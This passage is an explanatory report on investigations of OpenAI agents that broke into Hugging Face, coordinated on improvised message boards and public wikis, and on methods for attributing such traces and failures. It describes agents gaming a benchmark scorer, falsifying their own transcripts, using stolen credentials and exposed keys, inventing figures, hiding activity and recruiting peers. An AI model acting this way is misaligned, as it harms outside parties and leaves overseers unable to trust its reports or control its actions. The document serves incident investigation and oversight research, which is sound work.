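About 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands, so the great majority never took part. The agents that looked for ways to cheat usually had tasks that nobody could solve as instructed. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its target programs can't be exploited through the intended flaw. This defect was accidental, and it gave many agents a reason to try something else.

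### Six days at OpenAI

The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August, and spoke to nine of its researchers in some depth. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw chains of thought, and a copy of 1.2 million entries from the message board. Most entries were fragments of files, and the entries made up more than 70,000 messages and files when pieced together.

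The original plan was a single two-day visit. The investigators began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, and soon had about 285. To see how much was missing, they took a random sample of messages from the board and tried to find the agent that had written each one. They could trace only three of 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the agents' activity. It then invited the investigators back to work with a much fuller set.

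They ran the test again on the third visit and traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that produced them and six more to a likely author. METR concludes that the agents in its final set wrote well over 95% of the relevant messages. That is a fair best estimate, but with one message in a sample of 100 untraced, the true share missing could be nearly 5%.

The investigators discovered only on the third visit that some agents had falsified entries in their own transcripts. Had they written their report after the second visit, they would have treated those transcripts as reliable.

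The transcripts also lacked a time for each action, which made it hard to put 1,300 of them in order. The investigators found moments when an agent had seen the time, for example by asking its computer for the date, and estimated the times in between. They tested the method by hiding known times one by one and estimating them. In about 139,000 trials, half the estimates were within about 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes. The worst was off by about nine hours. The test favoured stretches with many known times, so errors are probably larger near the beginnings and ends of transcripts. The estimates are accurate enough to show that agents had the flags before they attacked Hugging Face, but not always to show which of two agents made a discovery first.

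### Answers or the scorer

The first public explanation was that the agents broke into Hugging Face to steal answers. Fortune (2026) reported on 29 July that they had been searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass ExploitGym, and The Decoder also wrote that they wanted to steal solutions.

METR concluded instead that the agents could already produce the flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and inferred that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. In their reasoning, they described an agent that had already seen its flag as "poisoned". They therefore put most of their effort into making a cheat look legitimate, and many hoped that Hugging Face held information about how the scorer worked.

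To check this, the investigators had a language model read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for new arrivals. An agent could have several motives:

| Motive in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
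| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The model labelled the scorer as the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or other attempts as the main motive for about 30%. The earlier explanation therefore had some basis but was incomplete. The investigators did not check the labels in detail, and they note that the two motives are hard to separate, since an agent might want records of other attempts to learn how the scorer had treated them.

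Also, the agents in the sample joined an attack already under way. The search for credentials had begun two days earlier, when the agent that started the board sought access to a restricted dataset of another model's attempts at a similar benchmark. The order of events is better evidence for METR's view than the labels are, because an agent that can already produce the answer has little reason to break into a company to find it.

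The agents also wrongly believed that the scorer checked how they obtained a flag. OpenAI had not implemented any such check, so they could have earned full marks by submitting the flags they had. An agent could test the belief only by submitting its answer, which normally ended its run before it could tell anyone the result. The mistaken belief shaped several days of work by hundreds of agents.

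METR also found evidence against Fortune's early suggestion that the models may not have considered their work cheating. The investigators checked between 10 and 30 transcripts and found that agents often wrote that what they were doing was unintended. They found none that concluded the attack on Hugging Face was part of the task. One agent acknowledged that it was out of scope but gave "task impossible, peers doing it" as its reason for continuing.

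A few agents held back. One decided not to take part, and another kept using its access but avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines. A third asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, and dropped the idea when another agent vetoed it as social engineering. A search of all the transcripts found that between three and six agents considered alerting a person, but none did.

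This fits what Hugging Face had seen. Adrien Carreira, who helped write its technical account, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. Hugging Face could see the caution in the agents' actions, but it needed OpenAI's transcripts to learn what they were looking for.

### What the message board added

The agent that started the board had a limited budget for its run. After about ten hours, it passed its notes to a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget. The new agent became a coordinator and, while active, sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work traceable to it.

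The agents also developed conventions for claiming work, pausing others and vetoing plans, and these sometimes worked. When the agent responsible for a shared file went quiet, another agent announced a countdown, heard no objection and replaced the file. Another allowed about 40 seconds for vetoes, received none and went ahead. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, agents began to sign important messages cryptographically, and 19 had published keys by the end of 13 July.

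The interaction most clearly affected what the agents could learn about the scorer. An agent working alone gains nothing from an experiment that returns results after its run has ended, but agents on the board set up such experiments for others, and one experiment revealed part of the command that started the scorer. Other agents risked crashing their own runs. Recruiters sought out agents that were nearly out of budget or already "poisoned" and argued that they had little left to lose. One recruit, asked to accept "permadeath", reasoned that it had no way to rescue its own task and agreed.

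It is much less clear how far the Hugging Face attack depended on the board. METR believes the group reached some milestones that even a long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. But it says this is hard to judge without further experiments, and that some of the coordination may have distracted agents from their goals. A single agent found both the credentials and the first weakness in Hugging Face's systems, so a smaller attack might have happened without hundreds of participants. However, that agent seems to have been looking for credentials because another agent had asked it to.

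The board affected how many agents took part. Among agents active on it, participation rose from about 20% to more than 90% after news of the first weakness spread. Only a quarter of the agents in the motive sample mentioned an assignment, which suggests that most joined because of what they had read. The 700 participants did not decide independently to attack a company, so their number can't be used to estimate how often an isolated agent would do the same.

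Preventing one agent from posting would probably not have stopped the communication. Other agents had started a different board about five hours earlier, using the same server in another way, and the agent behind the main board didn't know about it. A better comparison would be to rerun the same agents with no shared channel. METR could not do this with the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI said that its own researchers had no access either.

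### Falsified and missing records

At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contain falsified entries, which misreport either the command an agent ran or its output. All the examples METR found were small, obvious tests. In one, a command that should have returned "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST".

The agents' reasoning suggests that they wanted to deceive the automated scorer, not people. The difference matters little to investigators, who would rely on the same transcripts as the scorer the agents imagined. At least 20% of the agents expressed a clear interest in tampering, and some earlier searches with looser criteria found about 50%.

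METR acknowledges that a thorough falsification might leave no trace. Its main reason for doubting that this happened is that tampering that hides itself is far more advanced than the crude tests METR found, and agents would probably have left some intermediate cases as they progressed. The argument is reasonable, since the known techniques improved in visible steps between 9 and 11 July. It is weaker for the following week, when agents compromised more of OpenAI's infrastructure. By 19 July they had administrator access to the machines behind the message board, which OpenAI copied on 20 July. METR thinks it unlikely that agents had altered the messages by then, because they had little reason to, but can't rule it out.

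In its October 2026 post *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, METR argues that companies should protect the tools that record agents' actions as security-critical infrastructure.

Other records disappeared by accident. The agents' computing environments sometimes reset, which erased recent activity from the transcripts and from the agents' memory. In two cases an agent found messages it had written but did not remember sending. Some transcripts also end too early. METR estimates that its data include a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the main board. OpenAI estimates that this board carried at least 95% of the unsanctioned communication on the package server, but the investigators did not check that figure closely. Agents exchanged a smaller amount of material through outside services, including Hugging Face itself.

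### The runs that stopped on 12 July

Many agents, including the most important coordinators of the attack, stopped suddenly at about 01:30 on 12 July, for reasons that are still unexplained. They came from at least two batches with different starting times, and METR did not see them discuss a shared deadline, which makes it less likely that they ran out of budget. METR suspects that some outside process killed them, but the investigators did not examine the ends of these transcripts to confirm this.

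Why the runs stopped matters for judging both the agents and the response. If someone at OpenAI stopped them on purpose, a person intervened a day before Hugging Face locked the agents out. If a routine process or a fault stopped them, the attack lost its leaders by luck. Either way, the attack was already fading when Hugging Face acted on 13 July, so nobody knows how far the agents would have gone or whether they would have found what they wanted. OpenAI's records of its computing jobs could probably show why the runs stopped.

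### Analysis by a model that had taken part

The investigators could not have read everything themselves. METR says the transcripts are often many millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). Even if they averaged only one million tokens, the full set would contain about a billion words, which would take one person more than 30 years to read full-time at 250 words a minute.

The team therefore had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, using about $400,000 of free credit from OpenAI, or roughly $300 per transcript. The agents searched for particular kinds of behaviour, followed up the most interesting examples and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators then read selected passages.

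The analysis agents made some simple errors. One left out a large amount of data when it prepared a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The search for falsified entries missed those by the agent that had started the message board, so the count of 96 is probably too low. METR also used a text search to identify 351 messages as reports on the scorer, but it expects most of them to be false positives.

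A more worrying problem was that the analysis agents could be too lenient. One agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, with a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent that summarised the case did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second analysis agent, asked for a review, suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, partly because other agents on the board had approved the change.

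GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. METR found no specific case in which it lied in its analysis, but could not rule out that it had lied, or that reading about agents who helped one another had made it more inclined to protect them. A model that tends to adopt the viewpoint of whatever it is reading would make the same lenient errors METR describes without deliberately deceiving anyone.

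These weaknesses matter most for the finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people, because it depends on GPT-5.6 Sol recognising deception, and the known errors suggest that it missed or excused some. The size of the message board is more secure, since anyone with the data could recount the entries. The main sequence of events is also more secure, because it relies on messages that the team traced to their authors and on times that it tested.

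Having another developer's model repeat the analysis would have been a useful check, but OpenAI might not have wanted to send a competitor the unredacted reasoning of an unreleased model. Having people read a random sample of transcripts in full would avoid that problem but would take a lot of time. METR believes that a careful person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but three people clearly could not have covered this much material in six days without the models.

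### Questions the agreement excluded

Six of the agreement's seven questions resemble items in METR's July 2026 proposal: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, and whether they collaborated. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the benchmark had contributed.

The agreement did not include the proposal's questions about how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. An OpenAI researcher mentioned that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases. This might explain why they accepted assignments from strangers, but the investigators could not pursue the possibility.

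The investigation was also limited by the dates it covered. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7–13 July. The period formally began on 26 June, but the investigators saw only one transcript from before OpenAI replaced the server on 6 July. In that transcript, the agent discovers a message board that other agents are already using, so the evidence doesn't show how they started using it.

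OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) appeared on the same day as METR's report and covers some of what METR's excluded. Press accounts, including Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, give its main admissions. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* tracks the company's earlier corrections.

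| Topic outside METR's scope | OpenAI's position | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour before 26 June | It emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months before the incident | CyberScoop |
| OpenAI's own response | The company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them | Axios |
| Why it happened | Alignment failed as much as security did | CyberScoop |
| Whether normal safeguards would have helped | Those used in its products would have detected the incident as unsafe | OpenAI |
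| Other outside systems | Agents made limited use of four accounts on outside services | Dubach |

OpenAI criticised itself more than a company protecting its reputation might have. But saying that alignment failed only restates that the agents did what their developers didn't want. Dating the behaviour to May narrows the search for a cause but doesn't show which part of training produced it.

The two reports also do not confirm each other. OpenAI drew partly on METR's work for its own report, and METR did not see that report before publication or check its claims. Where the two agree, they may be relying on the same evidence. METR commented briefly on safeguards, saying that the disabled filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. This supports OpenAI's position, but neither statement is based on a test by outsiders.

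### The dispute over scope

Some readers objected that three people with seven approved questions could not provide real scrutiny. They wanted an investigation of the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure, which continued after 13 July, and experiments on the model responsible for most of the activity. Some also argued against calling the report independent, because OpenAI had chosen the scope, could remove non-public information and would decide whether to invite the investigators again. A few suspected that OpenAI wanted to hide research secrets or damaging facts.

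The investigators disclosed most of these limits. OpenAI allowed them to publish only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while their private report to the company had more than 100. OpenAI also removed details of how HPIM was trained and used. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where METR notes otherwise in the report.

The investigators also gave reasons for accepting the terms. METR depends on good relations with AI companies and did not want to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in after a serious incident. The investigators acknowledge that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. They also wanted to work quickly. On 3 August they sent OpenAI an optional proposal for broader data and said they were willing to continue without it, provided they could describe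 the gaps. OpenAI initially chose the faster course, and supplied most of the missing transcripts only after the tracing test had shown how much was absent.

This history weakens the complaint that OpenAI showed the investigators only what suited it, at least for the days covered. The final set came from a simple text search for agents that had used the board, and the investigators could test how complete it was. The complaint about causes is much harder to answer, because more transcripts from the same week would not have shown how training produced the behaviour, and the investigators had no access to the training data, the earlier boards or the model itself.

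Separate work has covered some of the excluded subjects. METR reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal system for detecting misaligned behaviour, and found several new vulnerabilities. Although these tests do not explain this incident, they help to show whether OpenAI would notice another like it.

### Other developers and other tests

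Several OpenAI researchers told the investigators that the models involved had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May. OpenAI's agents also left messages on the German programming wiki. Other companies' agents may behave similarly. METR notes reports of similar boards among them, including a report by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, on unsanctioned behaviour during its cyber tests. According to Dubach, OpenAI has said that incidents involving the institute and the security company Irregular were separate from the Hugging Face attack.

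If agents from different developers have independently found ways to communicate, a quirk of HPIM can't be the whole explanation. The developers may use similar training methods, or the test environments may share a weakness, such as storage that several agents can write to. Transcripts from one company aren't enough to distinguish these possibilities.

On 20 October 2026, METR also published a review of the section on misalignment in high-stakes settings in Anthropic's August risk report. Because METR was reviewing a company's written assessment rather than reconstructing an incident, the review can't be used for comparison with the agents in the Hugging Face case.

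If an early run leaves a message that later runs find, one unusual decision can appear in the results many times. Evaluators usually count 100 runs as 100 separate pieces of evidence about a model, so they need to check what shared data the runs could read and write before calculating a rate of misbehaviour.

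## Incidents reconstructed from public traces

Outsiders without transcripts can still study what agents leave on public websites. A wiki's edit history usually records the time of each edit and the name the editor chose, and some servers publish visitor logs. In 2026 four researchers used traces like these to reconstruct several weeks of messages between agents on a German wiki. They also made a good case that the agents were OpenAI's before the company confirmed it. But the traces don't include the agents' instructions or private reasoning, or show how many agents took part.

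### How the researchers found the wiki

After the attack on Hugging Face, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen searched the internet for other agents that might be communicating without permission. Press reports call them the Nightingale collective, and Von Arx runs an AI safety nonprofit called Nightingale. They published their report, *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, on 4 September.

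Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, quotes the appendix in which the researchers explain their method. They asked Kimi K3, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, what kinds of website an agent with restricted web access might still be able to write to. Its answers included forums, bulletin boards and early wikis, and when they asked for examples, it named a wiki program more than 20 years old. In late August the search led them to DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers. The OECD monitor lists this episode at least three times.

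Agents were easy to spot on DseWiki because hardly anybody else used it. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports about 20 edits in the previous decade, and Gulf News' *AI agents found an abandoned corner of the internet* reports about 10 in 20 years. On either figure, almost everything new came from the agents. Thirty strange edits could easily go unnoticed on a busy site, so a search of public traces is more likely to find agents on abandoned sites. It also misses agents that use private channels or sites that keep no history.

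### Six weeks of messages

Willison gives the main dates from the report, and tbreak adds the first successful edit to DseWiki:

- On 11 May agents posted test edits on the practice page of another wiki. They also tried to edit a group of German-language wikis.
- On 24 May they made their first successful edit to DseWiki and began posting lists of links.
- On 2 June a human moderator noticed what looked like spam and cleaned it up.
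- On 16 June activity rose sharply. The agents made about 13,000 edits over the next week.
- On 19 June agents noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, and began making backup copies with names that started with "ZZZ".
- On 22 June activity fell to zero.
- On 1 and 2 July there was a last burst of edits on a different topic.

The agents seem to have had web research questions to answer within a time limit, and they left answers for one another. Seetharaman and Satter report in *Exclusive-OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* that the agents also shared ways to cheat, get round OpenAI's restrictions and hide what they were doing. The researchers found efforts to tamper with the site. Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher at King's College London, called this a hacking attempt, which OpenAI disputed.

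For five days in June, the moderator deleted around 100 pages a day while the agents created about 400. The agents also kept replacing the front page with their own collection of links. Gulf News reports that the moderator restored it nine times.

The published totals vary. Seetharaman and Satter of Reuters report more than 15,000 edits, and SiliconANGLE reports roughly 17,000 posts. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) gives 18,000 messages under 3,700 different names. The researchers rebuilt deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, so the totals may differ partly because of what each count includes. Anyone can recount the messages, because the researchers published their data and Willison converted it into a searchable database.

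### Evidence pointing to OpenAI

The accounts on DseWiki called themselves agents, and about half had names that suggested a connection with OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". Public server logs showed that much of the traffic came from Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses. The researchers also connected some visits in the logs with OpenAI's staff.

Press accounts differ on the timing of visits from OpenAI. Seetharaman and Satter put repeated visits by OpenAI employees after the episode. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, writes that the agents' activity stopped abruptly after visits linked to known OpenAI web addresses. Both accounts can be true if people from OpenAI visited before and after the agents stopped.

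The order matters because the researchers inferred that OpenAI employees had noticed the agents and shut them down. Visits before 22 June would support that inference, while later visits would show only that people at OpenAI had taken an interest in the wiki. Even if the visits came first, the agents might have stopped because their training run or evaluation had ended as planned. The burst of edits in July also suggests that any shutdown was incomplete, unless a separate batch of agents made those edits.

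The logs and edits are observations, but the claims that one company operated the agents and that its staff stopped them are inferences. Several separate clues support the first claim. The second is weaker because it rests almost entirely on timing.

### OpenAI's statements

OpenAI confirmed the first inference within two days. Before publication, it told Reuters that it could not respond to a report it had not seen, but also that the activity in Germany was unrelated to Hugging Face. TechCrunch's *Another swarm of OpenAI agents reached the open internet* (2026) reports that a spokesperson would not say whether the agents were OpenAI's or when the company had learned of them. On 5 September OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had written to outside websites and that it had not publicly disclosed the episode.

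In its statement, OpenAI called the "wiki incident" a case of misalignment, similar to others it had already disclosed, and argued that the industry lacked a standard for reporting such cases. According to Nolan, OpenAI did not say in the statement what it had known or when. On 7 September the European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it an incident report about the wiki, but would not say when the report had arrived. The EU's AI Act gives developers of the most powerful general-purpose models 15 days to report a serious incident, and two days for the gravest. The date of OpenAI's report would help establish whether the company met any deadline that applied, and would show that it knew about the incident by then.

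Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known for weeks. Four said that some investigators at the company had wanted a wider inquiry but met resistance, including from legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged anyone from investigating the incident. The wiki's records can't settle this dispute because they don't cover discussions inside OpenAI.

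On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with six reports on behaviour it had seen in the previous six months. As described in TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI ammette*, none of the reports is about DseWiki. In one, separate instances of a model used an internal code repository as a message board while looking for files they could no longer reach. In another, agents that could not open each other's local files exchanged material through public file-hosting sites, which nobody had asked them to do or explicitly forbidden. These cases make the wiki episode look less exceptional but don't explain it.

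### Sites that volunteers found

Other people began looking for more sites within hours of the report. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent AI researcher in Germany, gave the published data to his own agent and told it to search for the same odd names and repeated phrases. He belongs to Swarmchasers, a Discord group that says it has traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) cautions that most of the finds consist of a handful of posts, that much of the material lacks independent confirmation, and that volunteers have not traced most of the sites to any company. The original researchers had by then added ten sites to their own report.

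*OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) describes a high-school teacher's chemistry wiki where agents made close to 30 edits between May and July. On several simple text-sharing sites, agents exchanged more than 100 messages, some about a task on cancer statistics in Iowa. Reuters lists two personal websites belonging to Polish tech workers, wikis about games, and a hobbyist site about text-editing software.

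Another researcher, Kenneth DeGraff, found that agents had collected access keys left exposed online and used them to query the FBI's crime statistics. The statistics were public, and the researchers stressed that the agents had not hacked a private FBI database. DeGraff also linked some of the activity to Vanderbilt University, where a public statistics page showed that agents had requested a single campus news address tens of thousands of times. These requests left the agents' crime-data queries, and one person's access key, in a log anyone could read.

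One of OpenAI's six reports describes a similar incident, in which a model looking for a California county's budget figures found an exposed key, used it without permission, and invented the figures when the key did not produce them. The resemblance makes it more plausible that OpenAI's agents queried the FBI data, but the tasks differ, so the report does not confirm DeGraff's finding.

News reports also disagree on how strongly the evidence links the new sites to OpenAI. Satter and Seetharaman attribute unsanctioned communications on more than ten of these sites to OpenAI's agents, citing six sets of independent investigators and data that Reuters reviewed. They consider the behaviour closer to spam than to hacking. Axios reported a day later that OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki. The reports may differ partly because the outlets counted different sites, since a list of every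 suspicious page will include weaker cases than a list of sites that several groups have checked. Agreement between groups is also weaker evidence if they all started from the same published data, as Wiedermann-Möller did.

### Transluce's investigations

Since 23 September, Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for studying AI systems, has published its own investigations of what it describes as further incidents of a similar kind. The first covers early agent activity and attempted hacking recorded on urlquery.net, a service that opens web addresses for users and publishes reports on them. The second, published a week later, covers US and Canadian government websites, where agents appear to have used aggressive techniques to get public data.

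Transluce's *Incident Investigations* also lists three posts by volunteers. Two of them carry the label "Model and operator unknown":

| Date | What the volunteers found | Attribution |
|---|---|---|
| 4 October | Two workflows analysed a recording of the jazz pianist Erroll Garner to answer a question from Humanity's Last Exam, a public test for AI models. One had spread its code across 42 web addresses. | Model and operator unknown |
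| 14 October | Somebody's agents may have searched five historical newspaper archives through urlquery. | Model and operator unknown |
| 14 October | Agents running public benchmarks tried to register with the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and get past checks meant to block bots. The volunteers could not establish that any attempt succeeded. | MiniMax M3 and M2.7, GLM 5 and 5.2, and Grok 4.5 |

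The EPA entry lists models from three developers, which is a reason not to assume that every strange agent on the web belongs to OpenAI. But the entry doesn't identify an operator, and anyone with access to one of these models can run it on a public benchmark.

It is also unclear whether the two cases with unknown operators are multi-agent incidents. Two workflows can analyse the same recording without either using the other's output. On DseWiki, by contrast, agents addressed one another and told others where to find the backup pages.

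### From a trace to an operator

An outside investigator trying to identify an operator has five main kinds of clue, each of which can be misleading: account names, network addresses, timing, wording and the content of the tasks.

Editors choose their own account names, so the names don't prove who ran the accounts. Hundreds of accounts calling themselves OpenAI researchers are worth investigating, but a prankster could have created them. An agent from another company could also choose such a name without meaning to deceive anyone, since a model trained on text written by ChatGPT may describe itself as an OpenAI product. About half the names on DseWiki did not suggest OpenAI.

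Network addresses are harder to fake because a server records them itself. But Microsoft rents Azure computers to a huge number of customers, and an Azure address alone doesn't show which of them sent a request. If an agent opens a newspaper archive through a service like urlquery, the archive records the service's address, and only the service may have a record of where the request came from. The visits linked to OpenAI are more specific than the Azure traffic. Few people had any reason to look at DseWiki before the researchers published their report, so repeated earlier visits from one AI company would be hard to explain as chance.

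The researchers treated the accounts' speed as evidence that they were automated. About 13,000 edits in a week is one every 47 seconds, day and night. A large group of people or a simple spam program could edit that fast, so the rate alone doesn't show that language models ran the accounts. The answers and the reaction to the deletions are better evidence, because a simple program is unlikely to notice that a moderator is working through the alphabet.

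The timing of posts can also sometimes show whether a person is steering an agent. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) studied Moltbook, a social network for AI agents where some accounts seemed to have become conscious, founded religions or declared hostility to humanity. Many of the agents used software called OpenClaw, which wakes them at regular intervals. Li measured how irregularly each account posted using the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by their mean. Gaps of 30, 30, 31 and 29 minutes give about 0.02, which fits an agent on a timer. Gaps of 2, 5, 90 and 23 minutes have the same mean but give about 1.2, which looks more like a person stepping in.

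Li applied the method to 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments and concluded that people had overwhelmingly driven the viral stories. The method depends on stable accounts and a known timer. As far as outsiders can tell, DseWiki had neither, so an irregular series of posts there could come from one agent directed by a person or from several agents sharing a name.

Shared wording helps investigators find new sites, but the wording used to find a site can't also count as evidence that the same agents wrote its posts. Wiedermann-Möller's agent searched for names and phrases from DseWiki, so every site it found was bound to contain some of them. Evidence of shared authorship has to come from something investigators did not search for, such as matching dates or the same unusual task. Shared phrases may also come from similar models or instructions. Now that the researchers have published their data,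 anyone can imitate the wording, so posts reliably dated before September are more valuable as evidence.

Task content can connect two sites if both contain work on the same obscure question. It can also suggest what the agents were doing, but such guesses may be wrong. Ars Technica thought the agents on DseWiki were probably taking a test of their hacking abilities, because many of the messages discussed ways around restrictions. The messages about timed questions point instead to web research. A publicly available test, like Humanity's Last Exam, reveals little about who is running it.

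Several weak clues can add up to a strong case. Suppose an investigator starts by giving OpenAI a 20% chance of being the operator, or odds of 1 to 4. Suppose also that Azure traffic is three times as likely if the agents are OpenAI's as if they are someone else's, and that names like "OpenAIResearcher" are ten times as likely. The odds become 30 to 4, a probability of about 88%.

Those numbers are invented, and multiplying them is valid only if the clues are independent. A prankster who wanted to implicate OpenAI could choose the names and rent computers from Azure, so the second clue would add less than the calculation assumes. OpenAI's admission removed most of this doubt for DseWiki. For the smaller sites, investigators may have only a few posts and a familiar phrase.

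### The five questions applied to DseWiki

Even with the operator confirmed, the public record answers some of the five questions much better than others:

| Question | What the public record shows | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Which model or program acted, and who operated it? | Good circumstantial evidence for OpenAI, which the company later confirmed | The model, and proof that every account was OpenAI's |
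| What happened, and in what order? | The sequence of edits and deletions | What agents read, and what they did elsewhere |
| What rule or reasoning drove each agent? | Advice and answers that agents wrote for one another | Their instructions and chains of thought |
| What did the interaction add? | Shared answers, shared methods and backup pages | How the same agents would have done alone |
| How did the disposition arise? | Almost nothing | The training history |

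Outsiders can be surer of the order of messages on DseWiki than of almost anything else about the incident. The wiki's server dates every edit by its own clock, whichever agent made it, whereas investigators of the Hugging Face attack had to estimate many of the times. The order is therefore fairly reliable, unless some of the attempts to tamper with the site altered its records.

The number of agents is much harder to determine. The 18,000 messages and 3,700 names average about five messages per name. If each agent kept one name, about 3,700 agents posted. There would be fewer if agents changed names between messages, and more if several copies of a model signed themselves "OpenAIResearcher". An average can also hide a few very active accounts. On Moltbook, four accounts wrote 32% of all comments. These figures exclude agents that read the wiki but never wrote on it.

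An agent's messages are also a poor substitute for its reasoning. They contain what it chose to tell other agents, and a message about avoiding detection does not always show who or what it wanted to hide from. On DseWiki that could have been the moderator, OpenAI's staff or, as in the Hugging Face attack, an automated scorer. Without the instructions, outsiders can't tell whether an agent knew it was not supposed to write on public websites. Von Arx told Reuters it was "extremely unlikely" that OpenAI wanted this, which is a reasonable judgement about the company but weak evidence of what each agent understood.

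The edits show that agents affected one another. Some warned about deletions, and others then created backup pages. But the edit history doesn't record whether an agent that read an answer later submitted it, so it can't show how much the shared answers improved the agents' results. A few popular pages might have helped hundreds of agents, or most of the 18,000 messages might have gone unread.

It is also unclear how so many agents ended up on one obscure wiki. Willison suggests that the model may have learned the location during training, which could have happened if agents that used the wiki earned higher rewards. The agents could also have found it by searching. They tried several wikis on 11 May, 13 days before their first successful edit to DseWiki, and Kimi K3 suggested the same general type of site when the researchers asked. Kimi's answer shows that a model can suggest old wikis without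 special training, but it does not explain why the agents settled on this one. OpenAI's transcripts could help if they show whether agents in June searched for a place to write or went straight to DseWiki.

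## How a proposed cause is tested

Explanations of an incident usually blame something specific, such as one agent's mistake or a missing safeguard. Researchers can test such a claim in two main ways. They can search the log of a failed run for the step that would have made the run succeed if the agent had done it correctly. They can also recreate the incident without the suspected cause and see whether the harm still occurs.

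### The earliest decisive error

The log-based approach is failure attribution. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave it a formal definition that later studies have largely kept. In their model agents take turns, so exactly one acts at each step. Write τ for the record of a run, and let Z(τ) be 1 if the run failed and 0 if it succeeded. Take a mistake that an agent made at some step, replace it with a correct action, and leave everything before it unchanged. If τ′ is the resulting run, the mistake is a decisive error when

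Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0,

which means that correcting one step turns a failure into a success. If a run contains several decisive errors, the definition picks the earliest.

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which agents had to count the films that two rankings had in common. At step 12, one agent retrieved a table with *Demon Slayer* in tenth place and *Wonder Woman 1984* just below it. At step 16, another agent put *Wonder Woman 1984* in the top ten instead of *Demon Slayer*, and at step 19 the system answered five films when the correct answer was six. The decisive error is at step 16, because the retrieved table was correct and the final answer only repeated the error.

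### Two corrections that would each have been enough

The answer is less clear in this invented case. A traveller asks three agents to book a three-night hotel stay for at most €500 in total.

| Step | Agent | What it does | Mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Researcher | Notes a price of €120 a night, although the hotel's page gives €210 | Yes |
| 2 | Booker | Works out a total of €360 and books | No, given the note |
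| 3 | Checker | Approves the booking without opening the hotel's page, which it had instructions to do | Yes |

The traveller gets a bill for €630. If the researcher had noted €210, the booker would have looked for a cheaper hotel. If the checker had opened the page, it would have cancelled the booking. Either correction alone would have prevented the bill, so the run has two decisive errors. Blaming the researcher because it acted first is only a convention. A company trying to prevent a repeat might do better to fix the checker, which could also catch other mistakes.

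A run can also fail in a way that no single correction would clearly have prevented. Suppose there is no checker, and the booker also enters the wrong month. Correcting only the price leads to a cheaper hotel in the wrong month, while correcting only the month still leaves a bill for €630.

Whether this run has a decisive error depends on what happens after the corrected step. Zhang and colleagues also correct the later actions. Under their method, once the researcher's price is right, the booker's month is right too, so step 1 counts as decisive. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead defines the test as rerunning the system from the corrected step. The booker might then choose either month, because language models don't always respond the same way to the same input. A single rerun can succeed or fail by luck, so measuring the success rate over many reruns would be more informative.

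### Collections of failed laboratory runs

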